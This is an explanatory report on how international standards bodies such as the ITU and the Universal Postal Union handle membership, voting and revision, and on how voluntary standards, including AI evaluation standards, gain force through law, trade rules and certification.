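# International bodies for AI standards and evaluation: membership, voting and revision

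## What does an international standards body do?

An international standards body is an organisation through which people from many countries agree on shared technical rules. It mostly produces documents, which cover subjects such as the format of telephone numbers, the dimensions of freight containers and the safety of household appliances. The best known are the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). These bodies cannot enforce their standards, most of which are voluntary, but firms and governments follow many of them, for reasons of law and trade as much as engineering. More recently, governments, companies and researchers have promoted international standards as a way to govern artificial intelligence (AI).

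The entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines a standard as a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". A specification that one firm writes for a single order is therefore not a standard. In ISO and IEC, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues, and does not require unanimity. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses a similar definition in its *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, but adds that compliance is not mandatory. The WTO definition also covers documents that a body adopted without consensus, so it suits bodies that decide by majority vote.

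A treaty regulation differs from a standard because states accept it as international law. The ITU publishes both. Its technical standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary. A manufacturer that ignores one on video compression breaks no law, but its device cannot exchange video with others. The ITU's Radio Regulations, which govern the use of radio frequencies, are a treaty, so a state that licenses a transmitter in breach of them violates an obligation to other states.

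### How a voluntary document gains force

The most direct way for a voluntary standard to become mandatory is for legislators to cite it in national law. Roberts and Ziosi explain in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that this lets a regulator use a standards body's technical expertise without rewriting its specifications. The European Union's AI Act takes a softer approach, called a presumption of conformity. Authorities will presume that a company which follows standards from the European organisations CEN and CENELEC meets the legal requirements those standards cover. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to show that it meets the requirements. Many of these European standards derive from ISO and IEC texts, so guidance from an international committee can become the easiest way to satisfy a statute.

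Buyers can have the same effect. When a ministry or a large retailer writes a standard into its purchasing terms, suppliers must meet it to win the contract. The WTO agreement leaves governments' purchasing specifications to a separate Agreement on Government Procurement. In private markets, Roberts and Ziosi point to a "New Walmart Effect", in which a few dominant firms change their suppliers' behaviour by demanding certificates. They expect less of this in AI because firms in many sectors use the same models, so no small group of buyers dominates.

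Trade law can require governments to base their rules on international standards. Suppose a government wants a safety rule for electric kettles and an IEC standard for kettles exists. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, the government must use the standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for its rule. It may depart from the standard only where the standard would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of reaching a legitimate objective, such as human safety or national security. If the rule follows the standard and pursues one of the objectives named in the agreement, Article 2.5 creates a rebuttable presumption that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. If the rule departs from the standard and may significantly affect trade, the government must announce the draft early, notify other WTO members and take their comments into account.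 In an emergency, it can adopt the rule first and notify them immediately afterwards. A member that objects can start a dispute at the WTO.

Sources disagree about how much force this adds. In *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*, written at the WTO, Wijkström and McDaniels (2013) describe an obligation that leaves flexibility over which standard to use and how to use it, and they trace friction in committee work, negotiations and disputes to that combination. Roberts and Ziosi describe only encouragement, and argue that the broad exceptions lead to divergence in practice. The treaty's wording ("shall use") supports reading it as an obligation, though the exceptions leave a determined government a good deal of room to deviate. The agreement covers products and the processes behind them but excludes services, so an AI system that customers use over the internet might fall partly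 or wholly outside it.

### Writing, testing, certifying, accrediting

People often say that a product is "ISO-certified", which runs together jobs that different organisations do. The kettle shows where they separate.

A committee writes the standard. For a kettle, its members might agree that the handle must stay below a set temperature while the water boils, and specify where to place the sensor and how much water to use. The committee's work ends there, and it does not examine any maker's kettle.

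A laboratory then tests the kettle by boiling water in it and recording the temperature of the handle. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary, defines testing as the determination of one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. Conformity assessment is a wider term for any procedure that checks whether a product, process or organisation meets a standard. For the kettle, it also includes comparing the recorded temperatures with the limit. The assessment is first-party if the maker does it, second-party if a retailer that plans to sell the kettle does it, and third-party if an organisation with no stake as maker or user does it. An outside consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under its control still performs a first-party assessment.

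The next step is certification, which ISO defines as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. The certification body examines the evidence on the kettle and, if it is sufficient, issues a certificate. A maker's own statement that its kettle meets the requirements is a declaration, not a certificate, even if it is honest. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of the bodies that check certifiers, makes this point in *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017).

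Accreditation gives people a reason to trust a laboratory or certifier, because it formally recognises that the organisation is competent to do its work. The country's national accreditation body usually grants it. Accreditation is not compulsory. According to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, a certifier decides for itself whether to seek it, and ISO says elsewhere that a certifier without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ceased operations on 1 January 2026, and the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has taken over its international role and that of the corresponding association for laboratories.

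ISO only writes standards. It does not issue certificates or, according to its *How to verify an accredited certification*, accredit certifiers. A committee with a financial interest in passing kettles would have a reason to set a lenient limit, and a certifier that wrote its own requirements could sell certificates that were very easy to earn. Separating these jobs removes some of that temptation, although a certifier is still paid by the firms it judges.

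If the maker wants to export the kettle, the importing country may insist on testing it again. A mutual recognition agreement commits one country to accept test results or certificates issued in another. The WTO agreement requires governments to accept foreign results "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance, and to take accreditation into account as a sign of competence. It also encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when another member asks, but doesn't require them to sign one.

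### Three kinds of body

The members of a treaty organisation are governments. Two examples are the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. The ITU also admits companies to its technical work, but only governments can adopt its treaties.

ISO and IEC are federations of national bodies. Each country has one seat in each organisation, filled by a national body that may be a public agency, a private association or a mix of the two. National bodies take part in the ISO/IEC committees that draft standards. A kettle manufacturer that wants a different temperature limit therefore has to persuade its own national body before it can hope to persuade anyone abroad.

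The remaining kind is an association of engineers or firms. The IEEE, a professional society of engineers, writes standards for computer networks and much else, and GS1, a non-profit whose members are businesses, maintains the standard for the barcodes on groceries. Newer associations for AI include MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes tests for AI systems, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

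The kind of body that issues a standard matters in trade law, though perhaps less than the reputation of the best-known bodies suggests. Roberts and Ziosi call ISO, IEC and ITU the "Big Three" and describe them as formally recognised by the WTO, but the WTO agreement contains no list of approved standards bodies. It defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. In 2000 the committee that oversees the agreement added principles for how standards are developed, including openness, transparency, impartiality and consensus. Weiss (2016) concludes that the process makes a standard international, not the organisation's name. He was writing on the website of ASTM, an American association that stands to gain if governments accept this view, but the view does fit the agreement's definition. If only some countries' bodies may join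 an organisation, the agreement classes it as regional, so a club of a dozen governments with advanced AI industries would struggle to claim that its documents were international standards under Article 2.4.

### Why the rules of membership, voting and revision matter

Membership determines who can write the text, and for a treaty it also largely determines whom the text binds. With voluntary standards, the two groups can differ. Article 2.4 has no exception for a country whose national body voted against a standard or never joined the committee, so such a country may have to base its kettle regulations on a document it opposed or never saw in draft.

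Voting rules determine how many members it takes to block a proposal. In a committee of 30 where everyone votes, one member can block a proposal if adoption requires unanimity, 11 can if it requires a two-thirds majority, and 15 can if it requires a simple majority. A lower threshold makes decisions easier to reach, but more members may have to live with a text they voted against. Firms and governments that reject a voluntary text can often ignore it, so a text adopted by a narrow margin may have little effect.

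Revision rules determine how long an error lasts. Suppose the committee set the temperature limit for the kettle's handle ten degrees too high. If it reviews the standard every five years and a revision takes three, a mistake found just after a review can stay in force for another eight. A statute that cites the old edition by date can keep the error in law even longer, until someone amends it. But each revision also requires manufacturers to redesign and certifiers to retest. A slow cycle is usually tolerable for kettles because their physics does not change.

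### What an AI evaluation is, and what a body for AI would have to do

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Suppose a tester gives a language model, a system that reads and produces text, 1,000 pairs of job applications and asks which candidate in each pair to interview. The two applications in a pair are identical except that one has a typically male name and the other a typically female one. A model with no preference would choose the man about 500 times. If the model chooses him 620 times, the evaluation has found a tendency to favor men. The pairs and the scoring rule form a benchmark if the tester keeps them fixed and uses them to compare different models.

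The figure of 620, like the temperature of the handle, is a measurement, and it becomes a pass or a fail only when someone sets a limit. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) separates the steps from a general aim to a verdict. A law may require AI systems to be fair; a standard turns this aim into specific requirements; an assessment procedure sets out how to test them; researchers and firms supply the tools and metrics; and certification confirms the result. Agarwal and Nene found gaps in this chain in their case studies on fairness and AI incident reporting, including a lack of standard assessment procedures.

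What the assessor examined also matters. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, so the certifier assesses the company's procedures and not its model's answers. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate while its model still chose the man 620 times.

GS1 has an easier task. It specifies how barcodes encode numbers and ensures that two firms do not use the same number for different goods. It does not have to judge whether those goods are safe. The standard works if scanners can read the code, and a firm that prints its barcodes differently mostly hurts its own sales. Roberts and Ziosi observe that standards for connecting things need little outside encouragement because companies see the benefit, and that there has been comparatively little demand for them in advanced AI. Most standards work in advanced AI has aimed to limit harm to other people or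 bring national rules closer together. Standards that limit harm typically need pressure from law, reputation or customers.

A body for AI would therefore have to choose which abilities and tendencies to test, and describe each test closely enough that two laboratories get comparable results. It would have to set limits for acceptable results or state that it leaves them to governments. Because developers update language models frequently, it would also have to state which version of a system a result covers. When a product changes after assessment, the WTO agreement limits reassessment to what is needed for adequate confidence that the product still conforms. The body would need to decide which changes to an AI system require a new test and how much of the old evidence still applies. Accreditors would need criteria for deciding which laboratories are competent to run the tests.

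## How does the International Telecommunication Union decide?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Governments and companies draft its technical standards together, but if they cannot agree, only governments can vote. Texts with more legal force are harder to adopt or change. A Recommendation, which is voluntary, can pass after a four-week comment period if nobody objects. An amendment to the ITU's Constitution needs approval from two-thirds of the delegations at a conference held every four years, and binds only the states that ratify it.

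### Members and votes

The ITU's 194 Member States are the Holy See and the 193 members of the United Nations. A UN member joins by acceding to the ITU's two founding treaties, the Constitution and the Convention. The Constitution requires a state outside the UN to first win the approval of two-thirds of the existing members, currently 130.

Each Member State has one vote, whatever its population or its contribution to the budget. According to ITU's guide to the 2026 elections, a state can vote only if it is a party to both treaties and is not in arrears with its payments. Its head of state, head of government or foreign minister must also have signed its delegation's credentials. However, under Article 28 of the Constitution, a state in arrears loses its vote only while it owes at least as much as its contributions for the preceding two years. A state that contributes 100,000 Swiss francs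 a year can therefore vote if it owes 190,000 francs, but not if it owes 200,000.

More than 1,000 companies, universities, research institutes and civil society organisations also belong to the ITU, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026), a reprinted ITU announcement. They have no vote at the governing conference. Those that join as Sector Members take part in the technical work of the ITU's radio, standardization and development branches. In the standardization branch (ITU-T), a Sector Member can propose new work and comment on drafts. It can delay a standard by objecting, but it needs support from governments to stop one.

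### The conference, the Council and the assembly

The ITU's highest body is the Plenipotentiary Conference. Every four years it elects the organisation's leaders, adopts its strategic and financial plans and, if enough states agree, amends the founding treaties. The most recent conference met in Doha, Qatar, from 9 to 27 November 2026.

The South African news site IT-Online (2026) reports that 179 Member States took part in the conference in Doha and reached consensus on the ITU's priorities, including AI. They agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", to support international AI standards and best practices that make communications more efficient and resilient, and to help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI. The priorities IT-Online lists do not include safety limits or a certification scheme for AI systems. A conference decision of this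 kind steers the work programme but does not create a technical standard, because a study group still has to draft each Recommendation and get it approved.

A Council of 48 Member States governs the organisation between conferences. It meets every year, oversees the secretariat and prepares the plans for the next conference. Each region has a fixed number of seats: 13 for Africa, 13 for Asia and Australasia, nine for the Americas, eight for Western Europe, and five for Eastern Europe and Northern Asia. The candidates with the most votes in each region win, normally in one round. If candidates tie for the last seat, the conference holds another vote between them, and if they tie again, the chair draws lots. A country may serve any number of terms. China and the United States both won seats for 2027–2030 (Business News This Week, *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board*,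 2026).

Technical standards have a separate governing body, the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, which also meets every four years. *Resolution 1* (ITU, 2022), the rules of procedure for ITU-T, gives the assembly the power to create or close study groups, the expert committees that draft Recommendations, and to approve, modify or reject drafts that reach it. An advisory group handles matters between assemblies. The assembly last met in New Delhi in 2024, where it revised the study groups' mandates but did not change *Resolution 1*, so the 2022 text remains in force (ITU, *WTSA Resolutions, Opinions and Actions*, 2024). Countries in Asia and the Pacific had proposed changes to it, and their regional organisation, the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, lists the outcome as an agreed "Action" rather than a revised resolution (APT, 2024).

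A study group needs a mandate before it can seek approval for a standard on a new subject. The ITU calls this mandate a Question, which describes an area of work that should normally lead to one or more Recommendations. A government or a company can propose one. The study group has to reach consensus on the proposal, and the advisory group then reviews it and may ask for changes. If the subject has policy or regulatory implications, the secretariat also gives Member States two months to reply, and the Question passes if at least 70 per cent of the replies support it. For an urgent Question without such implications, consensus in the study group can be enough. A study group may also agree to start work before the Question is approved.

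### Electing the ITU's leaders

The ITU elects its five top officials by secret ballot, and a candidate needs a majority to win. If nobody wins a majority in the first three ballots, members vote a fourth time, choosing between the two leading candidates. No rule eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes before then.

ITU describes a majority as more than half of the delegations "present and eligible to vote", not counting blank and invalid ballots. ITU's *Elections results for the posts of Secretary-General and Deputy Secretary-General* (2006) instead uses delegations "present and voting". It reports that 157 delegations cast ballots in the final round that year and two abstained, leaving 155 votes, so the winner needed 78.

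Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States won a second term as Secretary-General in 2026, with 164 of the 173 votes cast. The election of her deputy took longer.

The ITU's announcement of 16 November names Adel Darwish as the new deputy but doesn't give the vote count. *9 دول عربية تفوز بعضوية مجلس الاتحاد الدولي للاتصالات* (2026), from the Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad, puts his final total at 90 votes, after several rounds against candidates from Brazil and the Bahamas. If that figure is right, he had a majority under either wording of the rule, because even if all 179 states at the conference had been present and eligible, half of them would have been 89.5.

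The vote went past one round because no candidate had a majority in the first. If the post went to whoever had the most votes, the first ballot would have settled the matter unless the leaders tied. The ITU lets every candidate stay in the race for up to three ballots, so delegations can switch to someone who was not their first choice, and a candidate who starts behind can still win.

### How a Recommendation wins approval

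Most technical texts go through what the ITU calls the alternative approval process, which is set out in Recommendation A.8. The steps below follow the draft in ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023). According to ITU (2024), the current edition, from January 2024, "does not modify the alternative approval process". Its changes deal with copyright clearance, references to other organisations' documents, deadlines for making revised drafts available, and the deletion of old texts.

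After a study group drafts a standard, such as a method for measuring delay on video calls, the first step is consent, in which members at a meeting of the group or one of its working parties agree that the draft is mature enough to go forward. The director of the standardization bureau, which is ITU-T's secretariat, then announces a last call and makes the text available to all Member States and Sector Members.

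The last call runs for four weeks. Anyone who opposes the draft should give reasons and suggest changes that would make it acceptable. If nobody comments, or the comments only point out typographical errors, the draft becomes a Recommendation at the end of the four weeks without any government having to vote for it.

Suppose instead that a network operator objects that the method gives misleading results for satellite links. If a meeting is close, the chair of the study group can send the draft straight to it. Otherwise the chair starts comment resolution, in which experts try to settle the objection by email or in meetings. The rapporteur, the person in charge of the topic, normally has two weeks to collect all the comments in one document. Once the experts have revised the text, the chair decides whether to send it to an upcoming meeting or open an additional review.

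The additional review lasts three weeks. Members see the new text, every comment from the last call and how the experts dealt with each one. If they find nothing more than typographical errors, the Recommendation is approved. If they raise anything else, it goes to a study group meeting, which the director must announce at least three weeks ahead. A draft that goes through every stage takes around 12 weeks, plus the time the experts need to settle the comments and any wait for the meeting.

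At the meeting, the participants first try to reach a decision that nobody opposes, so the operator's objection still counts. If they fail, the draft passes unless more than one Member State present opposes it. Governments are supposed to consult the companies from their countries that are in the room, but the companies' own opposition no longer counts. To block the draft, the operator has to persuade two governments to oppose it, which is enough even if the other 38 states present support it. If the draft fails, the study group may authorise more work, or the chair may start another last call.

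During the meeting, an undecided government can ask for more time. The Recommendation is then approved unless that government tells the director within four weeks that it is opposed. A member that accepts the text with misgivings can have a note of its concern attached.

### Texts that affect policy or regulation

The ITU uses its traditional approval process, which formally consults Member States, for texts with policy or regulatory implications. These include texts on tariffs, accounting and certain numbering and addressing plans. A numbering plan, for example, can affect which telephone numbers a government controls. The ITU also uses this process for texts whose scope is in doubt. The resulting Recommendations have the same status as those approved through the alternative approval process.

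A member can challenge the choice of process before the last call starts. The member submits a written request with reasons, and another member has to second it. The governments and companies at the meeting then decide by consensus. If they cannot reach consensus, the Member States vote.

If a draft reaches a study group meeting after the last call, a government has another opportunity to stop its ordinary approval. Under A.8, that approval cannot go ahead if a Member State present declares that the text has policy or regulatory implications, or that there is doubt about it. The study group then uses the traditional process, or the chair starts a new last call. The rule appears in a clause about changes to a draft during the meeting, so it most clearly covers a text that delegates have just altered. *Resolution 1* refers to the clause more broadly, as the way to change the process after consent.

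One government can therefore have more influence than the voting rule in A.8 implies. It cannot defeat the video-call method just by opposing it, but it can declare that the method has regulatory implications, perhaps because regulators will use it to fine operators for poor service. If the draft then moves to the traditional process, any single government can stop its approval at the meeting by opposing it.

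The traditional process starts when a study group or working party "determines" that a draft is mature. After that, members cannot switch to the other process. At least three months before the meeting, the director must announce the plan to approve the draft, and members must receive the text in the official languages at least one month before the meeting. Member States, but not companies, have until seven working days before the meeting to say whether the study group may consider the draft for approval.

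The study group may go ahead if at least 70 per cent of the replies are in favour, or if there are no replies at all. Only replies that clearly support or oppose the step count. If 20 of the 194 Member States reply, 14 must be in favour, so seven opposing governments could hold up the draft. A favourable result only allows the study group to decide on the Recommendation at its meeting, where no Member State delegation may oppose it. A delegation can abstain, in which case its presence does not count, or add a reservation to the text. It can also ask for four more weeks, and formal opposition within that time sends the draft back to the study group.

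Member States can overrule one government's opposition to a draft by voting at the assembly. A study group can refer a draft there when it has failed to agree or considers the issue particularly delicate. But the assembly meets only every four years, so a government that loses the vote may still have delayed the draft for a long time.

*Resolution 1* also allows regional agreement, but only on tariffs and related economic questions, which Study Group 3 handles. The study group's regional groups can use the traditional process for matters that suit a regional solution. Only the governments in the regional group take part in the consultation, and the resulting Recommendation applies only to them.

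### Revising a Recommendation

A study group revises a Recommendation through the same two processes. The guideline in both is that once members have approved a text, they should normally wait a reasonable period, at least two years in most cases, before they seek approval to amend the same passage. Members can act sooner if the amendment adds to the earlier agreement without changing it, or if they discover a significant error or omission. For example, if the method for measuring video delay turned out to give wrong results, the study group could start a revision immediately.

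The study group can publish an implementers' guide for smaller defects and for technical errors that users need to know about before a revision is ready. The guide lists known problems and the status of their correction. A working party can agree on the guide if the study group's chair concurs. This lets the ITU warn users of errors quickly, but the guide does not amend the standard.

Removing an obsolete Recommendation can be harder than adopting one. Under *Resolution 1*, a study group can agree to delete a Recommendation that is obsolete or has been replaced by another, if no Member State opposes the deletion. The secretariat then informs the membership, and any objection within three months returns the matter to the study group. The study group can instead leave the decision to the next assembly.

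### Revising the treaties

ITU (1992) published the original text of the Constitution in its Final Acts. Article 54 covers the Administrative Regulations and changes to them. These regulations are binding and consist of the Radio Regulations and the International Telecommunication Regulations. Article 55 covers amendments to the Constitution, while the rules for amending the Convention are in the Convention itself.

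| Text | Who revises it | Support needed | When a revision binds a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Study group, or the assembly | Depends on the approval process | Voluntary, unless a law or treaty makes it binding |
| Radio Regulations | World radiocommunication conference | If there is a vote, more than half of delegations present and voting | When the state consents; if it signed, consent may follow from silence |
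| Convention | Plenipotentiary Conference | More than half of accredited delegations with the right to vote | When the state ratifies or otherwise formally accepts it |
| Constitution | Plenipotentiary Conference | Two-thirds of accredited delegations with the right to vote | When the state ratifies or otherwise formally accepts it |

Governments revise the Radio Regulations at world radiocommunication conferences. According to the ITU Convention, one or two of these normally take place between Plenipotentiary Conferences. Delegates usually seek consensus, because a frequency plan works poorly if a neighbouring country transmits on the same frequencies under different rules.

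A revision enters into force on the date set in its text, but only for states that have notified their consent by then. A state that has signed but not yet consented applies the revision provisionally, unless it objected to doing so when it signed. If it still has not announced a decision 36 months after the revision entered into force, the ITU treats it as having consented. This is a limited form of tacit acceptance, a rule by which an amendment binds members that do not object in time. It is limited because it applies only to states that have signed, so a state that refuses to sign does not become bound by staying silent.

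Between conferences, the 12-member Radio Regulations Board deals with problems in applying the treaty. It approves detailed rules of procedure, hears appeals against the secretariat's decisions and considers reports of harmful interference. The Board can therefore clarify how the regulations work in practice, but it cannot change the treaty.

Amending the Constitution takes much broader support. If all 179 states that took part in Doha had been accredited and entitled to vote, a constitutional amendment would have needed 120 votes, and a change to the Convention would have needed 90. These thresholds are based on the number of accredited delegations, so staying away has the same effect as voting no. If 150 delegations had voted and 110 of them had supported a constitutional amendment, it would have failed with 73 per cent of the votes.

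An amendment that passes takes effect on a date the conference chooses, but only among the states that have ratified or otherwise accepted it by then. A state cannot ratify only some of the amendments in a package. Because parliaments work at different speeds, some members can be bound by a new version while others are still bound by the old one.

### Dubai, 2012

The ITU's World Conference on International Telecommunications, held in Dubai in December 2012, showed the difference between adopting a treaty and binding states to it. The conference met to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how countries exchange telephone and other communications traffic. The ITU's leaders had said they wanted consensus, but near the end Iran called for a vote on a passage, backed by African states, about governments' right of access to international telecommunication services.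 The passage won by 77 votes to 33, with eight abstentions.

The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and many other countries refused to sign the finished text. They objected to articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, and to an attached non-binding resolution on the internet, because they thought these could give governments a basis for controlling the internet through the ITU. Supporters could reply that the treaty expressly excluded the content of communications. They also saw a legitimate role for governments in networks their economies depended on.

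Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 (62 per cent) did so at the conference, a simple majority but seven short of what a two-thirds rule would have required. The new regulations took effect on 1 January 2015 among the states that had accepted them. The 1988 version still applied to its other parties, including in their relations with states that had adopted the new one. The ITU convened expert groups in 2017–2018 and again in 2019–2022 to review the regulations, but their members could not agree on whether the treaty needed another revision.

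The split did little visible damage to communications, because operators already exchanged most international traffic under commercial contracts. A government could therefore refuse the new treaty with little consequence. Rejecting the Radio Regulations would do more harm, because a country outside them would find it harder to protect its transmissions from foreign interference.

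## How does the Universal Postal Union decide?

The Universal Postal Union (UPU), founded in 1874, is the United Nations agency for international mail and has 192 member countries. Its basic rules are very hard to change because an amendment to its Constitution needs the support of two-thirds of all members entitled to vote, including those that do not attend. Its detailed rules are much easier to change. A council of 48 members amends them about twice a year, and they bind every member.

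### Members and bodies

Any member of the United Nations can join the UPU by declaring that it accepts the Constitution and the other obligatory treaties. Under UPU's *Constitution of the Universal Postal Union*, as amended in 2021, a sovereign state outside the United Nations needs approval from two-thirds of the members, currently 128 approvals. Governments have four months to reply to an application, and the Union treats silence as an abstention, which doesn't count toward the 128. A member can leave by giving one year's notice.

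The members form what the Constitution calls a single postal territory. Each must exchange letters with the others and carry foreign mail in transit as it would its own, so a letter from Peru to Nepal can pass through a third country. Each government designates a public or private operator to do this work and must ensure that the operator follows the rules.

The Union's supreme body is the Congress, which meets every four years. Each member has one vote. The Congress amends the treaties, caps the budget and elects the Union's leaders. A delegation may represent one other country as well as its own, so a country that cannot send a delegation can still vote. In 2021, according to UPU's *27th Universal Postal Congress approves remote participation*, absent members could also vote electronically, though not in secret ballots.

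Two councils work between Congresses. The Council of Administration, with 41 members, supervises the Union and handles questions of government policy. The country that hosted the last Congress has the right to chair it, so the United Arab Emirates holds the chair for 2026–2029 (Emirates Post, *UAE chairs inaugural UPU Council of Administration meeting*, 2025). The Congress elects the other 40 members by region. It must replace at least half of the membership each time, and it cannot choose the same country three times in a row. The Postal Operations Council has 48 members and deals with technical, commercial and operational matters. At least a third of its members in each region must change at each Congress. The ITU's Council has no such limits on re-election.

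The International Bureau in Berne is the secretariat and a clearing house for payments between postal operators. Its Director General can serve only two terms. The 2025 Congress in Dubai re-elected Masahiko Metoki for a second term, which runs until the end of 2029, according to the Asian-Pacific Postal Union (APPU, 2025).

### Four layers of law

The Constitution contains the Union's basic rules, and the General Regulations set out how its bodies work and what members pay. The Universal Postal Convention covers letters and parcels, including what postal operators charge each other, and its Regulations add the operational detail. These four documents bind every member, but a separate agreement on postal payments, such as money orders, binds only the countries that join it.

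| Text | Who changes it | Support needed | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Congress | Two-thirds of all members with the right to vote | On the date the Congress sets |
| General Regulations | Congress | More than half of the members represented at the Congress with the right to vote; two-thirds of all eligible members must be present | On the date the Congress sets |
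| Convention | Congress | More than half of the members present and voting | On the date the Congress sets |
| Convention | Members, between Congresses | Two-thirds of the votes, with at least half of all eligible members taking part | On the date set in the amendment |
| Regulations | Postal Operations Council | More than half of the council's members with the right to vote | On the date the council sets |

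Members are supposed to ratify or otherwise accept changes to the first three texts "as soon as possible", but the changes take effect on the chosen date even if some members have not done so. The position of a member that never ratifies is less clear. Article 28 of the Constitution says that the duty to ratify amendments does not affect the Constitution's binding character, which suggests that a country is bound even if its parliament has yet to ratify. Article 24, however, says only that the treaties remain valid for the other countries that have accepted them. The ITU's rule is simpler, since an amendment to its Constitution binds only the states that have accepted it.

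A member cannot exempt itself from any part of the Constitution or the General Regulations. It can ask for an exemption, called a reservation, from a clause of the Convention, but it has to justify the request. The request also needs the same majority as a change to the Convention, so the other members can refuse it.

The Regulations need no ratification. The Postal Operations Council revises them within six months of a Congress and can amend them at any later session, subject to guidance from the Council of Administration on fundamental policy. UPU's *Overview of the Acts of the Union* lists amendments from seven consecutive sessions between 2022 and early 2025. The amendments from the second session of 2022 were all in force by 1 March 2023. A government outside the Postal Operations Council can submit proposals and attend as an observer, but it cannot vote on rules that its postal service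 must follow.

### What changed in 2025

The Dubai Congress adopted four amending protocols on 19 September 2025, according to *Twaalfde Aanvullend Protocol bij de Constitutie van de Wereldpostunie* (2026) in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch government's treaty series. The protocol for the Constitution, UPU's *Douzième Protocole additionnel à la Constitution de l'Union postale universelle* (2025), amends only Article 9, which now calls groups of members such as APPU "Regional Unions" instead of "Restricted Unions". It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and leaves the two-thirds rule unchanged.

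The *Fifth Additional Protocol to the General Regulations of the Universal Postal Union* reserves one seat on each council for Pacific island countries. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026 for the Council of Administration and takes effect a year later for the Postal Operations Council.

The protocol also makes it easier for members in debt to recover their rights, including the right to vote. From 1 January 2027, the Congress or the Council of Administration can, in exceptional circumstances, lift the sanctions on a country that pays at least half of its arrears, excluding interest. For debts that go back more than five years, paying the last five years' contributions may be enough. The Union does not cancel the rest of the debt, which becomes due again if sanctions are reimposed.

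These debts can lower the number of votes needed to amend the Constitution, because members under sanctions don't count toward the total. An amendment would need 128 votes if all 192 members could vote, but 115 if 20 of them had lost that right.

### The vote of 2008

In July 2008 the Congress voted on a new statement of the Union's mission in the preamble to the Constitution. The proposed text described the UPU's place in the United Nations and the postal sector's contribution to trade and development. Supporters argued that posts now did more than deliver letters and parcels, and some expected the new wording to help them get funding for development projects. The United States, backed by Norway, wanted the Union to keep to its core activities.

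The proposal failed, with 97 votes in favor, 28 against and 17 abstentions. Post & Parcel's *The UPU's mission to remain the same* explains that 171 of the 191 members at the time had the right to vote, so the proposal needed 114 votes and fell 17 short, the same as the number of abstentions.

The 171 eligible members divide as follows:

| Position | Members | Effect on the total in favour |
|---|---|---|
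| In favour | 97 | Adds one each |
| Against | 28 | None |
| Abstained | 17 | None |
| Cast no vote and recorded no abstention | 29 | None |

The last three groups had the same effect on the result. Any 58 members could have stopped the proposal by not supporting it. Of the 74 that did not support it, only 28 voted against. A government that disliked the text but did not want to say so could help block it by leaving the room.

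The proposal would have passed under several other voting rules. Of the 125 countries that voted for or against, 78 per cent were in favour. The rule for the Convention would have required 63 votes, and a rule of two-thirds of votes cast would have required 84. The ITU requires two-thirds of accredited delegations. If only the 142 countries that voted or abstained had been accredited, that threshold would have been 95, and the proposal would have passed by two votes.

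The UPU's rule protects members from changes that a faction could pass by turning out in force while others are absent. It also means that a change few members oppose can fail because too many are indifferent to it. The Constitution, as amended in 2021, still describes the UPU's mission mainly in terms of postal services that help people communicate.

### The dispute over terminal dues

When someone in China posts a small packet to a buyer in Ohio, the sender pays the Chinese post, but the United States Postal Service delivers the packet. The Chinese post therefore pays the American one a fee, called terminal dues. The Convention sets the rates for letter mail, which includes packets of up to two kilograms. The two councils share the preparatory work. According to the UPU's *Second Additional Protocol to the General Regulations of the Universal Postal Union*, the Postal Operations Council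 studies terminal dues and makes proposals, and the Council of Administration checks those proposals against principles it has set.

The system gave lower rates to posts in developing countries. The lower rates mattered less when most international mail was letters, but online shopping brought many more packets of goods. The United States complained that the rates did not cover its costs and that a foreign seller could sometimes send a packet to an American customer for less than a domestic seller could. Countries that benefited from the lower rates feared that a sudden increase would hurt their posts and small exporters.

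On 17 October 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Union. It said it would stay if it could set its own rates for incoming packets, known as self-declared rates. The other members had a year to respond, but the next regular Congress was not due until 2020, so they met at an extraordinary Congress in Geneva in late September 2019. An extraordinary Congress requires the consent of two-thirds of the members.

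The members had three main options. Option A kept the existing system but raised the rates faster. Option B let every country set its own rates almost at once. Option C combined the two and phased in self-declared rates over several years. The United States wanted Option B, which lost by 78 votes to 57, with nine abstentions. Because the rates are in the Convention, Option B needed only a simple majority of the votes cast, which was 68. The abstentions did not affect this threshold, though they would have for a change to the Constitution.

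The next day the members adopted a compromise without opposition. Countries could set their own rates from 2021, with limits on how quickly the rates could rise. Countries that received more than 75,000 tonnes of letter mail a year, including the United States, could start on 1 July 2020. Rates could not exceed 70 per cent of the domestic price for a similar item, so a post that charged its own customers $10 could charge a foreign post at most $7. The United States also agreed to contribute about 40 million Swiss francs to the Union over five years, and withdrew its notice to leave before the notice took effect.

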